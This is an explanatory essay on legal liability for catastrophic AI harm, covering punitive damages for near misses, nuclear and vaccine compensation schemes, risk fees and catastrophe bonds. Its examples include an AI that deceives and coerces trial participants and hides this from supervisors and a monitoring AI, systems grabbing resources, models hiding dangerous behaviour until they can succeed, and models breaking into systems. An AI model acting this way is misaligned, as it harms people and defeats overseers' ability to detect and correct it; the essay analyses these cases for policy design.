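Nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, destroys the courts or kills everyone. Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In theory, this would give developers a financial reason to prevent even human extinction. But American courts would probably strike down awards large enough to do this, juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities, and smaller accidents may not precede some catastrophes.

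### When nobody can pay or sue

After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. A smaller disaster could leave survivors but no working courts. If a disaster killed a million people, the courts might still work, but no company or insurer could pay what they awarded. Weil suggested on the AXRP podcast that the law could treat losses as too large for ordinary damages once they exceed what insurers will cover, which he put at about $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million in cost-benefit analysis of safety rules, so $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths. If a developer could show that it had $100 billion of cover, ordinary damages would apply to losses up to that amount.

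When the possible harm is larger than a company could pay for, the company can profit from taking a risk that is terrible for everyone else. Weil's example is a system with a 50% chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the total is $80,000 trillion and the expected loss is $80 billion. The expected loss is well above the company's expected earnings of $50 billion, but its owners would bear only a tiny part of it.

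Tort law also undervalues death. When someone dies, the estate can claim for medical bills, lost wages and pain before the death, and close relatives can claim for what they have lost. In almost every state, nobody can claim for what life was worth to the person who died. Weil points out that, taken literally, these rules would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive to suffer a loss. He doubts that a judge would apply the rules that literally, but he wants legislatures to change them so that courts don't undervalue catastrophes.

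### Charging for a near miss

Weil would use punitive damages to collect what a developer would owe for a catastrophe if anyone could make the developer pay. Criminal law similarly punishes attempted murder more severely than an assault that causes the same injuries.

His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and a weaker AI system that monitors it. The participants become seriously ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer released a system that deceives people to achieve its goals, and probably couldn't have been confident that the harm would be this limited.

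Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

That award is too small unless the accident was certain to happen. Suppose a release creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If there is a 1% chance of a related accident that victims can sue over, and the court adds $10 million in punitive damages when it happens, the developer expects to pay only $100,000 of them. The court must add $1 billion for the developer's expected payment to equal the expected loss. By the same reasoning, if the deception in the clinical trial had a 10% chance of happening, the punitive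 damages should be $20 billion.

Victims don't need this money to compensate them for their injuries, so Weil suggests sending part of it to an AI safety fund. If the fund took all of it, victims would have less reason to find out whether their accident was a near miss.

### Which accidents should count?

Weil does not want to add punitive damages to every accident. He wants them where the precautions that would prevent the accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. His formula for one claimant's punitive damages, from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is:

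S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the claimant's ordinary damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. EP measures how closely the claimant's injury is linked to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harm.

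Suppose the expected catastrophic loss is again $10 million, but the system could cause two kinds of accident: deceiving the participants in a trial or miscalculating a dose. Each has a 1% chance of happening and would cause $10 million of compensable harm. Making the system more honest would reduce deception and the catastrophic risk equally, so EP is 1 for deception. Improving its arithmetic would do little to reduce the catastrophic risk, so EP is 0.2 for dosing errors. The formula then adds about $833 million in damages after a deception and $167 million after a dosing error. The developer still pays an average of $10 million in added damages, but mostly for deception, the problem that could lead to a catastrophe.

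The formula also gives the developer a financial reason to make the catastrophe less likely. In the simpler case with one kind of accident, suppose the developer halves the chance of the accident without changing the chance of the catastrophe. The award doubles to $2 billion, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay at $10 million. If the developer halves only the chance of the catastrophe, the award falls to $500 million and the expected damages fall to $5 million.

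These results depend on CT being the harm the developer should have expected before the release. Weil defines it that way, but he also writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. A court that followed this advice after a single $10 million accident would set CT at $10 million and award $10 million in punitive damages, a hundredth of the correct amount.

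### Could the developer pay the award?

An award for a near miss can itself be too large to pay. In the extinction example, the expected loss was $80 billion. If a related accident had a 1% chance of happening, the correct award would be $80 billion divided by 1%, or $8 trillion. A developer with $240 billion, roughly what Anthropic held after selling its shares, could pay only 3% of that.

The threat would still matter, because the developer would face a 1% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $2.4 billion. Without the award, its only financial reason to prevent extinction would be the one-in-a-million chance of losing its $240 billion, an expected loss of $240,000. Weil's proposal would therefore make the developer far more cautious, though still much less cautious than it should be.

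Negligence's advantage over strict liability when a firm cannot pay may also apply to enormous losses. Ramakrishnan compares a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage with a more profitable one that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, but under negligence the safer release gives it a better chance of owing nothing. That incentive works only if a court still exists after the disaster, whereas Weil's award comes before the disaster.

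### What would the Constitution allow?

Trout (2024) objected in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that Weil's use of punitive damages is unprecedented and may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003).

In 1981, Curtis Campbell caused a crash in Utah that killed one driver and permanently disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, turned down offers to settle for $50,000, the most his policy covered, and assured him that his assets were safe. A jury found him liable for $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the excess and suggested that the Campbells put their property up for sale. It eventually paid the full amount, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith. The Utah Supreme Court approved $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

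The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the punitive award by six votes to three. It refused to set a fixed limit but said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It added that when the compensation is substantial, punitive damages might have to be no larger than the compensation. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the $1 billion award in the other example is 100 times.

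The table shows how much of the intended $10 million charge a court could collect on average if the developer had $5 billion, and how much if punitive damages were capped at nine times the $10 million in compensation.

| Chance of a related accident | Award needed | Collected if the developer has $5bn | Collected under a nine-to-one limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100m | 100% | 90% |
| 1% | $1bn | 100% | 9% |
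| 0.1% | $10bn | 50% | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | $1tn | 0.5% | 0.009% |

The constitutional limit reduces the charge much more than the developer's finances do, unless accidents are so likely that the award can be fairly small.

Parts of the opinion leave some room for Weil's proposal. The Court compares punitive damages with the potential as well as the actual harm to the claimant. It also accepts higher ratios when an especially bad act causes only a small financial loss, and suggests they might be necessary when an injury is hard to detect. But the Court says judges may not use punitive damages to decide other people's hypothetical claims, and most victims of a global catastrophe would not be parties to the lawsuit. The Court also worries that several juries might punish a company for the same conduct. Weil's formula addresses that worry if every jury uses it, because each claimant gets only a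 share of the charge.

The Court also rejected an argument close to Weil's. The Utah judges had defended the large award partly on the ground that State Farm would be punished in only one out of every 50,000 cases. Economists would say that a rare punishment must be large to make up for the cases that go unpunished. Weil similarly argues that the award for a near miss must be large to make up for the catastrophe that nobody can sue over. The Supreme Court replied that the odds of punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells suffered.

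### Does the developer have to be at fault?

Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Weil wants to remove this requirement, because even a developer that is neither malicious nor reckless can create a risk that it will never pay for. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should depend on the chance that a defendant escapes liability. Courts have not followed this advice, and Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect them to adopt his proposal.

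State legislatures could change the requirement. Weil accepts that they almost never make lawsuits easier to win, but he thinks they might do so for AI if the alternatives under discussion include banning or pausing its development. A statute might also satisfy some of the Supreme Court's constitutional concerns, since the Court wants companies to have fair notice of how severely they could be punished. The Court also compares punitive damages with the fines available for similar conduct, so a large statutory fine for creating a catastrophic risk would probably help.

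But a statute could not remove the constitutional issue of fault. In judging whether an award is reasonable, the Court gives most weight to how blameworthy the defendant was. The factors it considers include whether the harm was physical and whether the defendant acted deliberately or was indifferent to other people's safety. The clinical trial caused physical harm, which favours the participants, but a developer that had taken every known precaution would have a strong argument against a $2 billion punishment.

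Some developers might meet the existing standard for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer exposes itself to them if it knows its model could behave very dangerously and defends the release by saying it could not reduce the risk. The claimant might then win some punitive damages without any change in state law, but not enough to cover the expected loss from a catastrophe.

### Can a jury estimate the danger?

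Weil would rely on tests of the model commissioned from specialist evaluators. For each way a catastrophe might happen, the evaluators would estimate the probability that the model could cause it and the probability that the model would do so if it could. Multiplying the two probabilities by the size of the loss, then adding up the results for every scenario, would give a minimum value for N, because there might be dangers nobody had thought to test for.

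The jury would have to estimate the risk as it should have appeared when the developer released the system. The jury can learn from the accident what the developer should have known. The accident also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Neither effect should change the estimate of what was reasonable to believe at the time of release.

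Trout expects courts' estimates to vary widely and to leave out much of the available information. Expert witnesses could easily give very different probabilities. In the example with a possible $10 trillion loss, a witness who put the chance at one in 10,000 would support an award of $100 billion, while one who put it at one in 100 million would support an award of $10 million.

Weil replies that juries only need to be roughly right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This is true only if developers can pay the largest awards. If one jury in a hundred awards $100 billion and the rest award nothing, the average is the correct $1 billion. But a developer with $5 billion would pay only $50 million on average.

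Weil's best answer is his earlier point that regulators also need an estimate, and must make it before seeing a system fail. But regulators can often use a less accurate estimate. A regulator deciding whether to require a $2 million safety test only has to know that the benefit exceeds $2 million. It might believe the benefit is $50 million when it is $5 million, and still decide correctly. If a jury makes the same tenfold error, the award is ten times too large. Weil would respond that the regulator also has to know which test to require.

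A fixed formula would give juries less discretion. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a checklist of features that could make an AI system catastrophic, with punitive damages increasing as more items apply. Weil thinks Hanson's formula is arbitrary and that many of its items are matters of degree, such as whether a system is improving itself. He would welcome a simpler version of his own formula if someone could find numbers that juries can estimate more easily. A legislature could then require juries to use it.

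Trout also doubts that developers could learn what to fix from such uncertain awards, and suspects many would rather spend the money on lawyers than on fixes. Under Weil's formula, persuading a jury that the catastrophe was half as likely saves a developer as much as actually making it half as likely. Trout would instead have the government charge developers for the risk in advance.

### Would developers hide the warning signs?

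Punitive damages give a developer a strong reason to prevent near misses, but preventing these accidents may be cheaper than reducing the danger behind them. Suppose a $5 million filter stops a system from deceiving people in 90% of the situations likely to lead to a lawsuit. The chance of an accident falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the chance of the catastrophe stays the same.

If the jury understood that the filter had cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1%, it would raise the award from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the developer's expected punitive damages would stay the same. But if the jury still thought the chance was 1%, the award would stay at $1 billion. The developer's expected payment would fall from $10 million to $1 million, so the filter would be worth buying. It would make lawsuits less likely, but it would also remove a warning that might have led someone to fix the real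 problem. Weil acknowledges this danger and designed his formula to prevent it, but the formula works only if courts can tell which precautions reduce the larger risk.

Ramakrishnan worries that developers have an incentive to stay ignorant of risks. Punitive damages could also strengthen that incentive, because claimants could use a developer's own research to help calculate the award. A developer could not escape punitive damages by refusing to test its model, because the jury would consider what the developer should have known as well as what it knew. But if nobody had run a test, victims would find it harder to prove what it would have revealed.

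Some near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, may not produce a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan describes a similar hypothetical in which a model repeatedly gets into someone's database without damaging anything. The owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat but cannot recover the money in tort. If a court cannot award ordinary damages, it cannot add punitive damages to them.

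### What if there is no warning?

Weil's proposal can work even if no accident happens, as long as developers expect they would probably have an accident before a catastrophe. If they were careful enough, they might never have to pay. Weil agrees that several near misses would be better than one, because some victims won't sue and a single jury might set damages far too high or too low.

Whether to expect near misses depends on how AI systems fail. A system might deceive people in a clinical trial because its only goal is to finish the trial, even if it is caught afterwards. Another might try to take control of computers and money while it is still too weak to succeed, and hurt people before its developer shuts it down. Either failure could lead to a lawsuit.

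But a more capable system with longer-term goals might behave well until it could succeed. In the interview, AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that very capable systems might either cause no trouble or do serious harm and get away with it. Weil replied that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might, so developers would still have some reason to be careful. He admitted he doesn't know how likely this is. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen might also succeed on the first attempt, with no earlier failed attack to sue over.

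Trout's remaining objection is that courts may struggle to find accidents closely related to the catastrophe. In a later article, he makes a more hopeful argument that also depends on such a link. If smaller catastrophes are correlated with extinction, he says, preventing them should help prevent extinction too. Neither he nor Weil has shown how strong the link is. It is probably strongest for general failures such as poor containment, and weakest for a system that hides its dangerous behaviour to avoid detection.

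If developers and their insurers are confident that a catastrophe would come without warning, they have no reason to fear Weil's punitive damages, however large. Weil accepts that liability would not give developers enough reason to reduce such risks, and told AXRP that governments would need other policies for them.

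## What do compensation funds and government-backed cover add?

A compensation fund can pay people who would get little from a lawsuit, such as the victims of a bankrupt company or people who cannot prove whose product hurt them. Government-backed cover can pay for losses larger than private insurers will accept. But a fund can pay victims well while giving companies no reason to prevent the next accident. Whether it gives them one depends largely on how it raises its money.

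### Where the money comes from

Suppose there are ten firms like the one in the running example, and nine have not taken the $2 million precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%. The table shows what the tenth firm would expect to pay under four kinds of fund, all of which compensate victims in full.

| How the fund raises money | Firm's cost without the precaution | Firm's cost with it | Firm's choice |
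|---|---|---|---|
| Same levy for every firm, no lawsuits | $10m | $12m | Spends nothing |
| Levy based on each firm's risk, no lawsuits | $10m | $7m | Spends $2m |
| Fund pays victims, then recovers the money from the firm responsible | $10m | $7m | Spends $2m |
| All ten firms share the cost of each accident equally | $10m | $11.5m | Spends nothing |

Illinois's fuel tank fund charged every owner the same fee. The oil spill fund can recover money from the ship's owner, which preserves the owner's incentive to prevent spills as long as the owner can pay. The September 11 fund did not charge the airlines.

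If all ten firms share the cost of each accident, the tenth firm's precaution saves it only $500,000, so it won't pay for the precaution voluntarily. But the precaution also saves the other nine firms $4.5 million between them, which gives them a good reason to make the tenth firm take it. American nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents this way.

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

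Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure victims of a nuclear accident could collect compensation, and to reassure companies that feared enormous claims. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) conclude in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the act has achieved both aims at negligible public cost.

The Act directs the cost of an accident to the operator of the plant. Victims can still sue the company that designed the reactor, but the operator's insurance pays. Lawyers call this economic channelling (*Compensating Nuclear Damage*, 2008). If the NRC declares a severe release of radiation to be an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so its liability becomes strict in practice. With channelling, victims don't have to work out which company was at fault, and insurers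 don't have to sell separate cover to every supplier. But suppliers have less to lose from a faulty part, so the operator has to check their work.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains where the compensation would come from.

| Source | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500m |
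| Industry pool | Owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158m for each reactor | $15.0bn |
| 5% surcharge on the pool | The same owners, up to about $7.9m for each reactor | $0.75bn |
| Anything above about $16.3bn | Congress decides | Not fixed |

American Nuclear Insurers, a group of companies, sells the private insurance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3% of the limit. Trout expected AI developers to pay 6 to 10% for catastrophe cover.

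Reactor owners pay into the industry pool only after an accident. If an accident caused $5 billion of harm to the public, insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would share the rest, at about $47 million per reactor. The formula in the federal regulations (eCFR) does not adjust for safety, so the owner of a reactor with a perfect record would pay as much as the owner of the one that failed. The law also limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, which protects the owners' finances but means that collecting the maximum from each reactor could take more than six years.

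Taxpayers originally carried most of the risk. In 1957 a nuclear operator had to buy $60 million of insurance, and the government promised another $500 million. When Congress created the industry pool in 1975, each reactor's share was at most $5 million. In 1982 the number of large reactors licensed by the NRC reached 80, so the pool could provide $400 million. That and $160 million of private insurance matched the original $560 million, so the government's promise lapsed for large reactors. Today Congress is committed to considering further compensation but has not said where the money would come from, so *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar structure for AI, is only partly right to describe the government as the payer of last resort.

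The government still covers some losses from small reactors. The operator of a reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance and does not join the pool, and the government covers further losses up to $560 million. A similar exemption for AI start-ups would help them compete, but the public would carry most of the risk from the least experienced companies.

The largest American test of the system came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses.

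Private insurance covered all of the public's claims from the Three Mile Island accident. Cleaning up the plant itself cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times as much as those claims. The industry pool has never had to pay, so the Price-Anderson Act has worked well for modest accidents but hasn't been tested by a large one.

### Did sharing the cost make operators police one another?

Later in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the NRC as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

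The nuclear commentator Devanney argues that operators created INPO because the Three Mile Island accident made them realise they were insuring each other. This is doubtful, because the pool had already existed for four years, each reactor's share was still tiny by today's standards, and nobody had to pay into it after the accident. Operators had much more to lose from public hostility and tighter regulation, which could close plants that had nothing to do with an accident. According to Camacho, INPO's founding premise was that one accident could ruin every nuclear company.

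Insurance probably did more to strengthen INPO than to create it. The NRC requires operators to hold $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites, and only one company, a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, currently sells it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that the mutual requires its members to join INPO. Membership is legally voluntary, but an operator that left could struggle to get the insurance it must have. INPO can also bypass a utility's managers. In one case, it took warnings that the managers had ignored to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

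Nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal (2010). But the NRC also changed its rules after the accident, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-member plants to compare with. Reliability is also profitable. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive, so advice that prevents one can quickly pay for itself. An AI developer may see no such return from preventing a catastrophe that was unlikely to happen that year anyway.

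Nuclear start-ups have been slower to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers in April 2026. One of the others said it was too early to commit to a system built around large plants. The leading AI developers resemble these start-ups in some ways, since they are changing their technology quickly and have little experience of cooperating on safety.

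A pool would give AI developers a stronger financial reason to watch each other than nuclear operators had in 1979. If five developers shared the $15 billion that 95 reactors now share, each could owe $3 billion. But an AI disaster could frighten away all five companies' customers and investors just when they had to pay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors, examined a similar problem for nuclear regulators. More plants belonged to limited liability companies, which might not have the money to pay their share, and their parent companies might not have to pay it for them. An AI pool could require guarantees from parent companies, or collect some of the money in advance.

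### Is the cap a subsidy?

The meltdowns at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that operators and their insurers would owe at most $47.8 billion after a similar accident in the United States. Congress would have to decide whether anyone would pay the rest.

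The economist Anthony Heyes, in an article for the Cato Institute (2002), argues that a cap on liability is a subsidy even if no accident ever exceeds it. He gives the example that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. The subsidy is hard to measure. One study put it at up to $33 million a year for each nuclear reactor, and a correction that Heyes co-wrote cut that to about a tenth. He later called both estimates unreliable because they were based on using the premiums for smaller accidents to infer the risk of enormous ones. This method assumes that somebody at an insurance company knew the true risk, and Heyes thought nobody did.

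A cap on liability can encourage too much of an activity without making firms any less careful. Suppose the law caps the firm's liability in the running example at $50 million. The firm still spends $2 million on the precaution, because this saves it $2.5 million in expected liability. But each launch now costs the firm $4.5 million, while it costs society $7 million. The firm will go ahead with a launch worth $5 million, and society will lose $2 million. A cap of $30 million would also make the firm skip the precaution.

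Trout nevertheless wants a cap on AI developers' liability for catastrophes. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so victims would be better off with a cap well above the developer's own assets if the law also required the developer to insure up to that cap. He suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would mainly make developers do less, without making them more careful. He counts this as a disadvantage because AI could benefit many people who never pay for it. But developers should scale back projects whose expected harm exceeds their benefits, so the argument for a cap depends on whether it would encourage those projects or beneficial ones.

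Congress meant Price-Anderson to last for ten years, while the nuclear industry was young. It has extended the Act repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065. If legislators gave AI developers a temporary liability cap, they might find it just as hard to remove.

### The vaccine injury programme

The United States compensates people injured by routine vaccines differently. In the early 1980s, parents began suing over a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American manufacturers stopped making it, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress feared shortages and passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986.

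The programme it created raises money through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. Injured people bring their claims against the government in a special court. They don't have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If someone's injury fits the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Other claimants must prove that the vaccine caused their injury.

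Claimants must go through this programme before they can sue a manufacturer, and the Act then bars most claims. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), a girl developed seizures after a whooping cough vaccine in 1992. The programme rejected her claim, so her parents sued the manufacturer for failing to adopt a safer design. The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the Act blocks all claims over a vaccine's design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody to make manufacturers improve their vaccines as science advanced. A similar rule for AI would block the design claims that most product liability suits against developers are likely to depend on.

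By mid-2025 the programme had paid out more than $5 billion and compensated roughly 12,000 people, a little under half of those whose claims it had decided. Since 2006 it has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed.

Claimants complain that the process is slow and has become too much like a lawsuit. The Act set a target of 240 days for a decision, but disputed claims often take years, partly because the law allows only eight officials to hear them. Government lawyers contest many claims about injuries that aren't in the table. Payments for pain and suffering are still capped at the $250,000 that Congress set in 1986, although prices have nearly tripled since then. Meanwhile, the fund has built up a surplus of more than $4 billion.

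People injured by COVID-19 vaccines have fared worse. They have to use a separate programme, which Congress funds directly, and have only a year to apply. By mid-2025 it had received about 14,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments and had paid a few dozen.

The vaccine tax does little to reward safety. Congress first set higher rates for vaccines it expected to cause more injuries, such as $4.56 for the whooping cough combination and 29 cents for polio. In 1997 it replaced these with a flat rate of 75 cents. Even the original tax was the same for every whooping cough vaccine, so a manufacturer that developed a safer one paid no less tax. A safer version did replace the old one during the 1990s, after regulators approved it and health officials recommended it.

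### Could a similar fund work for AI?

A fund financed by a levy on all AI developers could compensate people even if they cannot trace their losses to a particular model.

Someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. Scientists can compare injury rates in people who have and haven't had a vaccine, which helps officials decide what to list in the vaccine injury table. AI has no comparable list of typical injuries. Fraud and computer break-ins happened long before AI, so a fund that paid whenever AI might have been involved could end up insuring people against crime in general.

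*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly produce public goods. This objection is weaker if developers finance the fund, but protecting them from lawsuits would still need a justification. Congress protected vaccine manufacturers because they were abandoning a product that public health depended on. The leading AI developers face more lawsuits every month and show no sign of leaving the market. Vaccines and nuclear reactors also need a regulator's approval before anyone can use them. American law requires no such approval for AI models, so removing liability would leave much less to restrain a careless developer.

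A safer design would copy the oil spill fund by paying victims quickly and then recovering the money from any liable company. The levy would cover only what the fund could not recover because the company was bankrupt or nobody could identify it.

### Should the state charge for the risk in advance?

A government may end up paying for a disaster even if it never promised to. Voters expect it to help victims, and it may not want an important industry to collapse. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that results when companies count on a rescue. If the firm in the running example thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the government will pay the whole bill, it expects to bear less than $40 million of the loss and skips its precaution.

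Trout's 2024 proposal would make the government's promise of a rescue explicit and charge developers for it. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to buy government cover for catastrophes that private insurers cannot pay for. If a training run created a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. A developer that could halve the risk for $20 million would do so, since its fee would fall by $50 million. The chance of a rescue would no longer weaken its incentive to reduce risk, because it would have paid for the rescue in advance.

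Officials would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster but rely on a survey for the probabilities. Most respondents would be independent experts, but developers would also take part. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer, predict what others will answer, and are rewarded if their own answer is more common than people predicted.

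Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a disaster is above 1%. If 40% of the experts say yes, but the experts typically predicted that only 20% would, those who said yes earn a bonus. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so here the score is positive for yes and negative for no. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do. An honest respondent should therefore expect their own opinion to be more common than the group predicts, provided that most of the others are honest too.

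A developer would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and fining companies that collude. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the formula Trout favours, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would get $4 million if one developer gave $4 million, but $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, with the government paying the other $12 million. This would encourage research that helps the whole industry but that no developer would pay for alone.

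The proposal avoids several problems with Weil's punitive damages. The government would not have to wait for a near miss, persuade a jury or stay within constitutional limits on punishment. It could even charge for the risk of extinction. No insurer or government could pay a claim after an extinction, so the fee would work simply as a tax on risk. In Weil's example of a project with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, the fee would be $80 billion, and the company would cancel the project because it expected to earn only $50 billion.

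But if the experts put the chance at one in 100 million, the fee would be $800 million and the project would go ahead. The survey can only draw out knowledge that people already have, which was Heyes's point about the nuclear estimates. If the fee is too low, the shortfall is a subsidy, as it is with a cap.

The fee also has to reflect what each developer does to prevent a disaster. Trout criticises the fees that the government used to charge nuclear operators for its cover. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so they rewarded operators only for building smaller plants. He wants AI fees to depend on the computing power used in training, but they would have the same flaw unless the experts also considered each developer's precautions.

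Governments have found it hard to charge for government-backed cover. The US federal terrorism insurance programme, which AI Frontiers recommends as a model for AI, requires certain insurers to offer cover and to pay a deductible based on their premiums. The government shares the losses above a threshold. It charges insurers nothing in advance, although it can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on customers' policies. Good security therefore doesn't reduce what the owner of an office building pays for the government's part of the cover.

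### Catastrophe bonds

Investors, rather than the state, could take on some of the risk. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes similar bonds for AI.

A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly sum, like an insurance premium. If no catastrophe happened before the bond expired, the investors would get their money back. If one did, some or all of the money would go towards compensation, and the investors would lose it. Because the money would be set aside from the start, it would still be available if the catastrophe bankrupted the developer.

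The contract has to define a catastrophe precisely, and Reti and Weil consider three triggers:

- A court awards damages against the developer. This is accurate, but victims and investors could wait years.
- Something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. This is faster, but the event might turn out to be harmless, or a real disaster might not match the definition.
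- Total losses from AI across the industry pass a threshold. Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a careless one.

They suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event would move the money into a protected account and a court would later decide whether to release it.

Investors in the bonds would want a high return for a risk that nobody understands well. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and estimate that developers would have to pay 10 to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. The market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if governments made the bonds compulsory. Even $5 billion would be only a quarter of the $20 billion in damages that Trout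 used to test whether developers could pay.

One drawback is that an AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall, so investors could lose money on the bonds and on their other holdings at the same time. Hurricanes rarely cause this problem. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies.

Each developer's payments would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, based on independent tests and audits. Because the cover would be expensive, this would give developers a strong incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a developer with a $100 million bond cuts the expected loss from 2% to 1%. If the price fell in proportion, the developer would save $5 million to $7 million a year, although investors' expected losses would fall by only $1 million. An improvement in safety could therefore be worth paying for even if the index missed most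 of it.

Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating, but Weil later cited credit ratings as a warning about lenient verifiers. Investors would lose money if the index understated a risk, so they would have a reason to question it. But unless they understood AI safety better than the people who compiled the index, they might simply charge every developer more. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors could not tell how high the risk was.

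These bonds would not limit what a developer owes, so they would not create the kind of subsidy that Price-Anderson does. An expected bailout could still distort their price. If Congress protected a developer from lawsuits after a disaster, as it protected the airlines, no court would award damages, and a bond that depended on a court's decision would never pay out. Investors who expected this would accept a lower return, so the developer would pay less for a risk that had moved to taxpayers. A bond that paid out automatically after a measurable event would avoid this problem, but only if the disaster matched the event specified in advance.

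## Can liability reach open-weight developers and those who misuse their models?

Liability can reach some open-weight developers, but it rarely reaches the people who misuse their models. Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, has plenty of property that an American court could seize. A Chinese laboratory may have none in the United States, and a criminal who modifies its model may be anonymous, poor or abroad. The law could instead put duties on the companies that run open-weight models, build products with them, or own the systems that criminals attack. Victims can sue these companies more easily, but each controls only part of the risk.

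### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can look for suspicious requests, close accounts, and correct or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this to copies that other people run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that copies are often modified several times in different countries, which makes it harder to find a point where anyone could intervene.

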